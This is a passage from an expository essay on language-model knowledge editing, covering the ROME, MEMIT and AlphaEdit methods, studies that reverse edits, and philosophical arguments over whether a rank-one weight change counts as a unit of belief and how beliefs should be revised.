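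After the edit in GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original in 100 percent of cases on the edited prompt and 96.4 percent on paraphrases. For neighbours, the original answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. In GPT-J, the new answer was more probable on 99.1 percent of paraphrases, while the score for neighbours fell from 83.0 to 78.9 percent.

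The other methods of 2022 did well on paraphrases or on neighbours, but not on both. When Meng and colleagues trained one layer of GPT-J on the new statement, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 96.6 percent of paraphrases, but the score on neighbours fell to 10.3 percent. Limiting how far each weight could move raised the score on neighbours to 78.6 percent but cut the paraphrase score to 47.9 percent.

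The edited models' text was also often consistent with the edit. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text consistent with the new fact more often than text from the model with limited weight changes, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

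All of these scores came from editing one fact at a time. They also compare only two answers, so a perfect score shows that "Rome" became more probable than "Paris", but not how the edit affected whatever had favoured "Paris".

### Thousands of edits

The leaks from separate edits add up. After a thousand edits, the Louvre's key has moved by the sum of a thousand vectors, and that sum can be large even if each vector is small.

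Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. It no longer requires each new value to come out exactly. Instead, it looks for the best compromise between the new pairs and the old ones. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the new values and what the matrix returns now, the change is

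$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

$C_0$ has the same role as ROME's $C$, but its overall size now matters. The editor sets that size, and a larger $C_0$ protects the old pairs more.

With only one new fact, this update is ROME's multiplied by $a/(1+a)$, where $a = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$. If $C_0$ is the identity in the example above, the factor is one half. The tower's key then returns $(1, 2.5)$, so "Rome" is still the top answer, and the output for every other key changes half as much as it did under ROME. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, so no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, starting with the lowest, and recomputes the keys after each step because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

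"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" tested its method, MEMIT, by inserting 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The edited model answered 96.7 percent of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7 percent of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6 percent, compared with 27.0 before editing. After 10,000 successive ROME edits instead, GPT-J answered 21.0 percent of the edited questions correctly, down from 26.4 percent before any editing, and 0.9 percent of the unrelated ones.

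When edits are made one at a time, MEMIT slows the accumulation of damage but does not stop it. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J this way, with facts from a sample of 2,000, and the score for neighbours declined continuously.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the leaks altogether by confining each edit to directions that the preserved keys do not use. Let $K_0$ hold the keys for 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions none of those keys use. Then $PK_0 = 0$, and so

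$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

whatever $\Delta$ is. For example, suppose we want to edit the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and preserve $(0, 1)$. ROME, with $C$ as the identity, would move the preserved key by 0.6 of the edit. The projection removes the second direction and leaves only $(0.8, 0)$ of the key to work with. Multiplying the desired change by the row $(1.25, 0)$ gives $(0.8, 0.6)$ the full edit and $(0, 1)$ nothing. However, the unprotected key $(1, 0)$ now moves by 1.25 times the edit. If the subject's key had lain entirely along the preserved direction, the edit would have been impossible.

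A sample of 100,000 real keys probably has at least a small component in every direction. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^T$ are rarely exactly zero, so they also keep directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, which the sampled keys use very weakly. Their proof that edits leave preserved facts unchanged therefore holds only approximately in practice, and only for facts whose keys resemble the sample.

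After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta with eight billion weights, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 98.9 percent of the edited prompts with AlphaEdit and 65.7 percent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit also scored higher on neighbouring facts, at 67.9 percent against MEMIT's 51.6 percent. But that score was 89.5 percent before any editing, so the projection did not fully protect the facts most at risk.

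Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the original study's scores for edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbours on all three models, but not its scores for generated text. They traced part of the problem to a faulty text-generation function. Replacing it brought the unedited models close to the published scores, but text from the edited models stayed incoherent. They could not determine whether the software or the editing was at fault. A test that compares the probabilities of two answers would not detect such incoherence.

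AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, but it failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3, where the new answer won less than half the time. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the running vector. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this caused the failure on Gemma-2, because the method assumes that a change to the matrix reaches the running vector without rescaling.

Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, success on edited prompts was between 48 and 50 percent in all four models they tested, about what random preferences would give. At 10,000, it was still 48 percent in GPT-2 XL but had returned to 98 percent in GPT-J. There is no obvious reason why further editing would repair a model, and they say the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. Even so, the projection only postpones the damage.

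### An answer that arrives early

An edited answer can emerge at an earlier layer than the original did. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" and converted the running vector into scores over the vocabulary after each layer. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39 of 48, where "Cape" (probably the start of "Cape Town") was the eighth most likely token. "South" became the most likely token three layers later. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. They take this difference as a sign that the edit did not update the model's knowledge of Musk's birthplace in the way editors intend.

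This is only one fact, but a difference of 15 or more layers is large. It may be partly due to how ROME chooses $v_*$. The search runs for up to 20 steps and stops early only if its loss falls to 0.05, which requires a probability of about 95 percent for the new answer. On facts that GPT-2 XL knew, it gave the correct token an average probability of only 27 percent. The search therefore targets much higher confidence than the model normally has, and a value that strong could make the new answer the top prediction at an earlier layer even if the network stored and used it like any other value. The early rise is good evidence that the inserted value is unusually strong, but weaker evidence that the network stores or uses it differently.

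### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, investigated whether edits to different facts rely on the same weights. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the mask entry by entry deletes every weight where the mask has a zero.

They made 3,000 separate ROME edits and trained one mask on all the resulting matrices. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, kept the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model, and deleted no more than about 10 percent of the weights. They then tested the mask on 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 other facts.

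An edit counts as reversed in their results if the original answer is again more probable than the new one. The last column shows how often the masked model's most likely token matched the unedited model's.

| Method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top token as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
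| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without a mask, the original answer was more probable in at most 7 percent of cases. The ROME masks also reversed edits to ten kinds of relation that were absent from their training, in 77 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59 percent for Llama-3.2. When Holmov and colleagues made new ROME edits with the mask in place, their success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

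To explain these results, they measured how much each layer's attention and feed-forward outputs added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers after it then contributed far more than usual. The later feed-forward layers' contributions followed roughly the same pattern for the new answer as for the original. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention. In Llama-3.2, this extra contribution came later, around layers 19 to 21, and the mask removed it too.

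They conclude that an edit works by drawing excessive attention to an amplified signal, so it suppresses the original fact but leaves it in the network. They think this also explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts, and that methods like ROME may be unable to work any other way.

### Suppressed or overwritten

The conclusion is partly true by construction. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so whatever the other layers contributed towards "Paris" is still in their weights. It remains unclear what happened to any part of the fact that was in the edited matrix.

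Bringing back the old answer does not settle this, because subtracting the whole update would also bring it back, by restoring the old value. Deleting weights is more informative because it doesn't restore any old values. In the small example, the edited matrix has rows $(0, 0)$ and $(5, 3)$. If we delete the 5, the tower's key returns $(0, 0)$, which favours neither city. If a full network answered "Paris" after such a deletion, the answer would have to come from somewhere else.

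But the masks leave about 85 to 95 percent of the edited matrix in place, and some of the old answer could survive there. The search for $v_*$ makes "Rome" probable, but it doesn't require the new value to lose everything that favoured "Paris". So the recovered answer could come from other layers, what remains of the edited matrix, or both.

A reversal means only that the original answer has become more likely than the new one, and both can still be very unlikely. In Llama-3.2, the unedited model gave the original answers an average probability of about 0.0025 percent, and the edited model gave the new ones about 0.02 percent. At such low probabilities, a change in which answer is more likely is poor evidence that a stored fact has come back. In Meng and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one in only 78 percent of cases before any editing.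 If the two studies used similar facts, a reversal rate of 82 percent is about as high as one could expect from removing every edit completely, but the unedited model had no clear knowledge of many of those facts. Matching the unedited model's top token is a stricter test of whether its behaviour has returned, though that token need not be the correct answer.

It is also unclear how specific the mask is to the edit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had changed the deleted weights only about a tenth as much as the average weight in the matrix, so the mask often removes weights that the edit barely changed. Holmov and colleagues also reversed more than 90 percent of edits without training a mask, by deleting the 30 percent of weights that had changed most. In the experiment with new edits, they compared the mask, which they had trained to make edits fail, only with editing without a mask. We therefore can't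 tell how much of the fall in success from 98 to 38 percent any deletion of that size would have caused. Since 38 percent of edits still succeeded, the deleted weights are not strictly necessary for an edit to work.

The finding that one mask reverses edits to unrelated facts still holds up well. It is good evidence that ROME edits share something that does not depend on the fact being inserted. This may be the very strong push towards an answer that the search for $v_*$ builds into every edit.

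An edit can also both overwrite a fact in one layer and suppress it in the network as a whole. In the small example, the edited matrix no longer favours "Paris" for the tower's key, so the edit has overwritten what that matrix held. If three other layers each still add 1 to the score for "Paris", the whole network gives "Paris" 3 and "Rome" 5, so the edit has suppressed an answer that the network still partly supports. To measure how much of the original fact was in the edited layer, an experimenter could replace that layer's output at "Tower" with a neutral vector that favours no new answer, and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls.

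The claim that changes to the weights can only suppress a fact is harder to defend. In the experiment by Guo, Syed and colleagues on athletes' sports, retraining brought back far fewer of the old answers after changes to the lookup layers than after changes to the layers chosen by causal tracing. How much of the old answer survives therefore depends on which weights the editor changes. The researchers used ordinary training instead of a rank-one update, so their result does not show that ROME could remove as much.

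## Whether a rank-one change can be a unit of belief

Suppose an editor keeps copies of GPT-J from before and after the edit about the Eiffel Tower. The copies differ only by one matrix, $\Delta$. Adding $\Delta$ makes the model place the tower in Rome, and subtracting it makes the model place the tower in Paris again. So if the edited model believes that the tower is in Rome, the simplest conclusion is that $\Delta$ is that belief.

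Philosophers of mind take this kind of claim seriously. In *Reduction of Mind*, David Lewis holds that mental states are identical to physical states, specifically neural ones. He thinks the identity is contingent, so the physical state that is a certain belief might not have been that belief. $\Delta$ is a candidate for such a physical state, and it fits in a small file. The matrix it changes has about 67 million entries, but $\Delta$ is the outer product of a vector with 4,096 entries and one with 16,384, so 20,480 numbers specify it.

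In *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Daniel Dennett describes the picture of the brain that goes with this idea, in which the brain keeps a library of sentences in its own language and learning that giraffes are mammals links the mental word for "giraffe" to the one for "mammal". He asks whether, if that were so, a clever neurosurgeon could wire in the false belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. ROME looks like the same operation on a neural network.

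A unit of belief needs more than an effect on answers, though. It should represent a definite proposition. A system should be able to gain or lose it separately, as Henry lost only his belief about the car keys. Systems that share a belief should have the same kind of state, or saying that they share it would tell us little about how they work. There should also be some way to count beliefs, since "one belief" has no meaning without one.

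These conditions could easily be too strict. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* points out that many strict definitions of belief exclude beliefs that real people hold, so if human beliefs also fail a condition, failing it is no special objection to $\Delta$. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems with editing, some of which concern the prior question of whether language models have editable beliefs at all, or are more like databases or simulators of agents. We can grant that the edited model has the belief and still ask whether $\Delta$ is that belief.

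### What the matrix is about

ROME's update can be written as

$$\Delta = d\,u^T, \qquad d = v_* - W k_*, \qquad u \cdot k_* = 1$$

where $k_*$ is the tower's key, $v_*$ is the new value, and $u$ is $C^{-1}k_*$ rescaled. Every key's output therefore moves in the same direction, $d$, and only the amount, $u \cdot k$, depends on the key. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes rank-one changes made by training in the same way, as a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the activations) "whose weight depends on the input".

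Neither $u$ nor $d$ specifies a relation, because the tower's key is the same whatever words follow the name. If the model answers "Rome" after "is in" but not after "was designed by", it is because later layers use the same vector differently in the two cases. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) argues that edits made by ROME-like methods spread too far because these methods change how the network represents the subject and mostly ignore the relation. Its method, built around the relation, did over 30 percent better on a test of whether an edit affects only the intended relation, and still did well on the usual tests.

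A defender could reply that one word often expresses a whole proposition. "Rome" does so when it answers "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", because the question supplies the rest. That seems right, but it makes $\Delta$ only part of the vehicle. The state whose content is the full proposition would also have to include whatever in the later layers supplies "is located in".

The dependence on the rest of the network extends beyond the relation. We could add $\Delta$ to a different network, and the most favorable case would be one that gives exactly the same answers as the first. Such a network is easy to build by reordering the middle units in a feed-forward layer, which makes no difference as long as the rows of $W_{fc}$ and the columns of $W_{proj}$ are reordered in the same way.

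In the small example used to illustrate ROME, $W$ had 2 and 3 on its diagonal, the tower's key was $(1, 0)$, the Colosseum's was $(0, 1)$, and the edit added $(-2, 5)$ to the first column. Swapping the two middle units and then adding the same $\Delta$ gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 2 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this network the tower's key is $(0, 1)$. Its output is $(2, 0)$ both before and after the transplant, so the network still places the tower in Paris. The Colosseum's key is $(1, 0)$, and its output goes from $(0, 3)$ to $(-2, 8)$. The matrix that changed the answer about the tower in one network therefore only strengthens a true answer about the Colosseum in its twin.

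Separately trained networks differ by more than the order of their parts. *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* (2025) reports that weight changes learned by one model fail when added directly to a model with different pretraining, because the two models' parameter spaces are misaligned. Transforming the changes to fit the second model's coordinates improved the results substantially. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compared two image models trained on different data. Their representations had much the same geometry, and a learned map brought their coordinates closer together without changing distances or angles. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) aligned separately trained image models with a reordering of parts that, as in the small example, doesn't change what each model computes.

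I think the transplant shows that $\Delta$ doesn't have its content all by itself, but not that only a whole network can have content. The word "chat" means a cat in French and a conversation in English, and a French sentence still has content even though it would mean something else, or nothing, in an English book. Similarly, the belief could still be $\Delta$ as it functions in this network. The alignment studies even help the defender, since they suggest that a suitable translation might carry a belief from one network to another. But they moved changes for whole tasks, and it is much less clear that a translation would preserve a change to one fact.

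### Adding and removing one at a time

Undoing an edit by subtracting $\Delta$ is a poor test of separability, because this works for any change to the weights, including a random one. We learn more from what happens when one edit follows another.

Suppose the editor first moves the tower to Rome, using the value $v_1$, and then changes its designer to Gaudí, using $v_2$. The key is the same both times (if the editor averages over the same random texts), and so is $u$. The two edits give

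$$W_1 = W + (v_1 - Wk_*)\,u^T$$

$$W_2 = W_1 + (v_2 - W_1k_*)\,u^T = W + (v_2 - Wk_*)\,u^T$$

The last step uses $W_1k_* = v_1$, so $v_1$ cancels and the total change is again a single rank-one matrix. If the search for $v_2$ happened to preserve what made the model answer "Rome", that one matrix now holds two facts. If it didn't, the edit about the designer has erased the edit about the location. Either way, "one edit, one fact" fails when someone edits two facts about the same subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) observes that editing research usually changes one relation per subject, and so may miss how edits to related facts disturb one another.

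A more basic worry about calling $\Delta$ a part of the model is that it is the difference between two networks, and a difference need not be a part of either. Someone may be ten centimetres taller than their sister, but no particular ten centimetres of their body are the difference. The original model is also the edited model plus $-\Delta$, so by the same reasoning $-\Delta$ would be the original belief that the tower is in Paris. But nobody put $-\Delta$ into GPT-J, and it would have been different for the same original belief if the editor had chosen another false answer, such as Berlin.

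The defender has a good answer for the new belief, though not for the old one. Researchers already treat differences between networks as objects. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) defines a task vector as a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before, and task vectors can be added, subtracted or merged. A program can also keep $\Delta$ in a separate file and compute $Wk$ and $\Delta k$ separately before adding them. $\Delta$ is then as much a part of the system as any layer, and the system gives the same answers, apart from rounding. Whether it has a belief surely can't depend on whether a programmer stored $W$ and $\Delta$ separately or as one matrix.

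So the worry has little force against an edit with a known starting point, but it is much more serious for what GPT-J learned in training. There is no copy of GPT-J that differs from the original only in lacking a belief about where the tower is, so there is no baseline to subtract.

### Why so many different changes work

Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J succeed at almost any layer, so any one of many matrices could install "Rome". Even within one layer there are infinitely many, because any $u$ with $u \cdot k_* = 1$ gives the tower's key the same new output. These matrices differ only in how they change the outputs for other keys. ROME uses $C$ to select one, so a different sample of Wikipedia articles would give a slightly different matrix for the same fact.

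Training can also produce different vectors for the same knowledge. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, what some functions with meaningless code names do, using only inputs and outputs as training data. They could do this by learning a single vector to add at the code name, after which the model could describe the function in words. But five training runs for the same function produced vectors that were not very similar to one another. The learned vectors also did not resemble the obvious candidate, the average activation for the real function's name minus the average for the code name.

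Differences of this kind don't refute the identification by themselves, since a belief could be one physical state in one model and another in a different model, much as one song can be on a record and in a file. But a single model can have both states. Suppose the editor makes a full edit at layer 6 in one copy and at layer 10 in another, then adds both matrices to a third copy. If each matrix is the belief that the tower is in Rome, the third copy has that belief twice. Nobody counts people's beliefs this way. Someone who has read in two books that the tower is in Paris has one belief with two sources.

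*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation of why edits work in so many places. It examines interventions on a single direction in a network's activations. The experimenter measures the activations' component along that direction on one input, then sets the component to that value while the network runs on another input. If the output changes accordingly, the direction seems to carry the information.

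Their toy network shows how this can mislead. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first hidden value does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always zero. If we run the network on 1 and replace the component along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with its value from a run on 5, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output changes from 1 to 5. The intervention works perfectly, although the network normally sends its input through $h_3$, which the intervention does not change. The intervention gets the difference between 5 and 1 from $h_1$ and changes the output through $h_2$, a dormant pathway.

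Feed-forward layers have plenty of room for this. $W_{proj}$ compresses a long list of middle numbers into a vector a quarter as long, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of that list have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model complete a prompt about one subject with the answer for another, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that $W_{proj}$ maps to zero. Replacing the layer's entire list of middle numbers with the list from the other prompt barely shifted the model's preference between the two answers, so the layer didn't normally determine which one the model preferred.

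They then showed that, in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is close to an intervention of this kind. Much of what $u$ responds to seems to be information about the subject that $W_{proj}$ had been discarding, and the edit connects it to the output. The edit can succeed whether or not the layer stored the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found. For Makelov and colleagues, the illusion is inferring from the edit's success that the fact was in the edited layer. They don't consider the edit itself an illusion, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

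Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that if changing a direction changes the output, this shows something about how the network represents things, even if part of the direction has no effect through the later weights. They tested the toy network's $h_3$, which is supposed to be the genuine route, by removing that part. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ failed the test. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, which makes it look like the better of the two. If what remains is rescaled to length one, both directions give 5, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

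This is a fair criticism of the toy example, and Makelov and colleagues accept that its labels are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the directions. But their argument about real networks has other support. In a task about names in GPT-2 Small, for example, they found directions that worked even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so those directions can hardly reflect anything the layer had learned.

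Wu and colleagues also object that Makelov and colleagues fitted each factual direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts, so it reveals little about how GPT-2 XL represents locations in general. But ROME also fits each edit to one fact, so this objection doesn't undermine the comparison between factual directions and ROME edits.

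The two sides agree on more than their argument over the word suggests. A dormant direction by definition doesn't vary across ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) concludes that moving the activations along it produces states that ordinary inputs do not. An edit of this sort can open a new route to "Rome" beside whatever used to lead to "Paris", rather than replacing one belief with another of the same kind. That would also help explain how one mask could reverse many unrelated edits. The edited model's state and the original's would then be different kinds of state, even though they belong to one network and concern the same tower.

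### Rank and number

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, not the number of facts it holds. The two edits to the tower gave one rank-one matrix that could hold two facts, while MEMIT changes six matrices in GPT-J to insert a single fact.

Rank-one changes can also make a model better at solving math problems, which nobody would describe as adding facts. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, on a thousand worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a rank-one addition to each of 448 matrices. This raised the model's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 23 to 50 percent, while training all the weights raised it to 60 percent. Over three benchmarks,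 the additions recovered between 73 and 90 percent of the gain from full training, using less than 0.03 percent as many trainable numbers.

It would be odd to say that this model had acquired 448 beliefs, or that it had acquired only one. Another language model, asked to label what made each rank-one change active, found a single clear meaning for only 22 percent. A sparse autoencoder trained on the 448 activity levels extracted about 2,000 features. Labels made by a language model are rough evidence, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't suggest that each change has its own content.

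In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, in a variety of scenarios, without telling it which option was which. The model could then report whether it was risky or cautious. The addition they trained, at a single layer, had rank 64, but it added nearly the same direction, up to sign, at every token they checked, both in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It therefore acted almost like a rank-one matrix, and one direction was enough to change the model's answers across a whole domain.

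*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) suggests how so small a change can have such a large effect. In nearly every comparison, adding trained steering vectors improved performance in mathematics about as much as training the full model. The paper adopts the working assumption that such a vector can only amplify what a network already contains. If that is right, most of the ability was there beforehand. A change of low rank can still engage much of the network, because rank measures only how simple the change itself is.

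Counting by propositions instead doesn't settle how many beliefs an edit adds. If the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy and not in Paris, so the editor may have added one belief or three. Dennett's neurosurgeon has the same difficulty. A patient who believes they have an older brother in Cleveland should also believe that they have a brother, that they aren't the eldest child, and that they have a relative in Ohio. Egan similarly noted that people gain and lose beliefs in small clusters. Since there is no agreed way to count people's beliefs, the lack of one for $\Delta$ is a weak objection.

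However, a person's beliefs cluster mostly through logic and evidence, while the facts that $\Delta$ changes cluster first of all because their keys overlap. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can therefore move the Louvre there too, although neither location implies anything about the other. The model will place the tower in Italy only if the rest of the network works that out, and establishing whether it does takes separate tests.

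One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to what the defender needs. They trained Gemma on the distances and compass directions between a disguised city, such as "City 12345", and other cities. With one learned vector added at the code name, the model could sometimes name the real city and answer further questions about it. Someone who learned that City 12345 was Tokyo would immediately be able to answer a similar range of questions. But the vector can't plausibly contain all those facts about Tokyo, so it more likely leads the network to use what it had already learned about the city.

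### A unit of intervention

The best defence of the edit is that $\Delta$ makes the difference between having a belief and not having it, even if $\Delta$ is not itself a belief. Similarly, a mutation in a single gene gives a fruit fly white eyes instead of red. Making a red eye takes many genes, and the mutated one doesn't contain a colour, but among flies that are otherwise alike, the difference in that gene explains the difference in eye colour.

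$\Delta$ explains why one copy of GPT-J answers "Rome" and the other "Paris" in the same way that a mutation explains why one fly has white eyes and another doesn't. This explanation holds even though the transplanted $\Delta$ has no visible effect, because the mutation also has no visible effect in a fly whose eyes are already white for another reason. It also holds even though edits at other layers give the same answer, since combinations of mutations in other genes can turn the eyes white too. The editor can count interventions without knowing how many beliefs they changed.

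I think this defence is correct, and it covers everything editors need in practice. But it also means that $\Delta$ isn't a unit of belief, for the same reason that a gene difference isn't a unit of eye colour. If the edited model believes that the tower is in Rome, that belief is a state of the network that $\Delta$ helped to bring about. The belief also depends on the layers that produce the tower's key and those that read the new value.

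Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, give a practical reason why a single triple seems like the natural thing to edit. Most editing research deals with facts, they say, because facts are the "most operationally tractable case". A triple gives the researcher something definite to change and a target output, and there are established ways to score the result. These reasons for testing with triples would be just as good if models stored nothing in units of that size.

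Ramnauth and Scassellati compared facts with four other things a model can learn, including new words for existing concepts and rules about when to behave in a certain way. They trained small additions to Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model in its early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. New facts carried over to unfamiliar test questions 82 percent of the time with additions in every layer, 63 percent with additions only in late layers, and 20 percent with additions only in early layers. But additions only in late layers were 24 percentage points better than additions in every layer at not applying a fact where it didn't belong.

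For rules of behaviour, late layers were best for learning what to do, and middle layers for learning when not to do it. A rule such as "refuse if the request mentions a password" has no subject, relation and object, but a model can still learn it separately and apply it too widely or too narrowly, as it can with a fact. Across five models, the choice of model accounted for 34 percent of the variation in these patterns, and the kind of thing being learned for 25 percent. So even for one kind of learning, there was no standard place in a network to make the change.

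## What else must change when one belief changes

After its edit, GPT-J generates text that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including matching directions from Berlin. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would also expect the ticket office to be in Italy, and would be puzzled by a photograph of the tower beside the Seine. If an edited model has no such expectations, whether it has the belief at all depends on how closely anyone's beliefs have to fit together.

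### Weak and strong holism

Holism about belief, in its weak form, is the view that having one belief requires having some related ones. A child who repeats "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" without knowing that Rome is a city, or that a tower is a building, doesn't yet believe anything about where the tower is. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that we can identify a belief only by its place in a pattern of other beliefs, most of which make sense together.

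Strong holism is the view that the content of each belief depends on all the others. Philosophers often trace it to W. V. Quine, who compared a person's beliefs to a web. Quine's central point was that we test beliefs against experience together, so a person can keep any one of them by changing enough of the rest. Core beliefs are harder to give up than peripheral ones, but any belief can be revised. This account of revision leads to strong holism only if we add that the content of a belief depends on what would count for or against it.

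Editing experiments can't test the strong form. If it is true, making a model believe that the tower is in Rome slightly changes the content of everything the model believes, including its beliefs about giraffes. Unchanged answers about giraffes wouldn't be evidence against this, because the same words could now express slightly different content. Experiments can test the weak form, which requires a model with the new belief to have at least some of the beliefs that go with it. The weak form doesn't specify exactly how many, so a model could fail several tests and still have the new belief, but not if it failed nearly all of them.

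### Making room for a tower in Rome

Theories of rational revision deal with a further question, which is what a believer ought to change on accepting something new. The classic one is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that includes everything that follows logically from its members. If $K * R$ is the set after revision by a new sentence $R$, the postulates require, among other things, that

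- $R$ is in $K * R$;
- $K * R$ is consistent, unless $R$ contradicts itself;
- if $R$ was compatible with $K$ to begin with, $K * R$ is $K$ plus $R$ and whatever follows from the two together.

The guiding idea is to give up no more than consistency requires. Suppose someone believes that the Eiffel Tower was built in Paris (A), that it still stands where it was built (B), and that nothing stands in both Paris and Rome (C). They then accept that the tower stands in Rome. A, B and C together rule this out, but any two of them are compatible with it, so giving up one is enough. They could give up B and conclude that the tower was built in Paris and later moved, or give up A and conclude that it was built in Rome. Giving up C would be bizarre, but it would also restore consistency.

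All three revisions satisfy the postulates. To choose among them, the believer needs a ranking of which beliefs to give up first, and logic doesn't supply one. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* notes that philosophers have proposed many standards for this choice without agreeing on any.

Bayesian theories replace full belief with credences, which are degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. On learning $R$, a Bayesian's credence in any hypothesis $H$ becomes

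$$P(H \mid R) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } R)}{P(R)}$$

Suppose the believer starts with a credence of 0.999 that the tower is in Paris, 0.0008 that it was built there and moved to Rome, and 0.0002 that it has always been in Rome. After learning that it is in Rome, they have a credence of 0.8 that it moved and 0.2 that it was always there. Someone who started with the two small numbers swapped would end up with 0.2 that it moved and 0.8 that it was always there. Both have updated perfectly, yet they disagree about whether visitors to the 1889 World's Fair saw the tower in Paris.

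Usually a person learns only that somebody reports the tower to be in Rome. Suppose their credence in Rome starts at 0.001, and the source would certainly report Rome if it were true and would do so one time in a hundred if it were false. Their credence should then rise to about 0.09, so they should still think the tower is in Paris. An edit has no source, so it leaves open even whether a rational agent would accept the new claim.

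### Twelve problems and a Bayesian test

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* builds its case on difficulties like these. Five of its twelve problems concern what an edited model ought to do:

- The right response to new information depends on background beliefs, which editing studies don't check.
- Many edits fit several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else.
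- Editors would like to be able to change any belief, but nobody can list what would follow if the moon were made of cheese.
- An edit comes without a source or a conversation that would help to interpret it.
- Working out consequences takes computation, so even a rational agent has to stop somewhere.

The tests have three more problems. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Test questions are often vague or have several right answers. In CounterFact, for instance, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", but a Google search lists 13 professions. Most tests also replace true answers with false ones, but in practice editors want to correct errors, which is harder.

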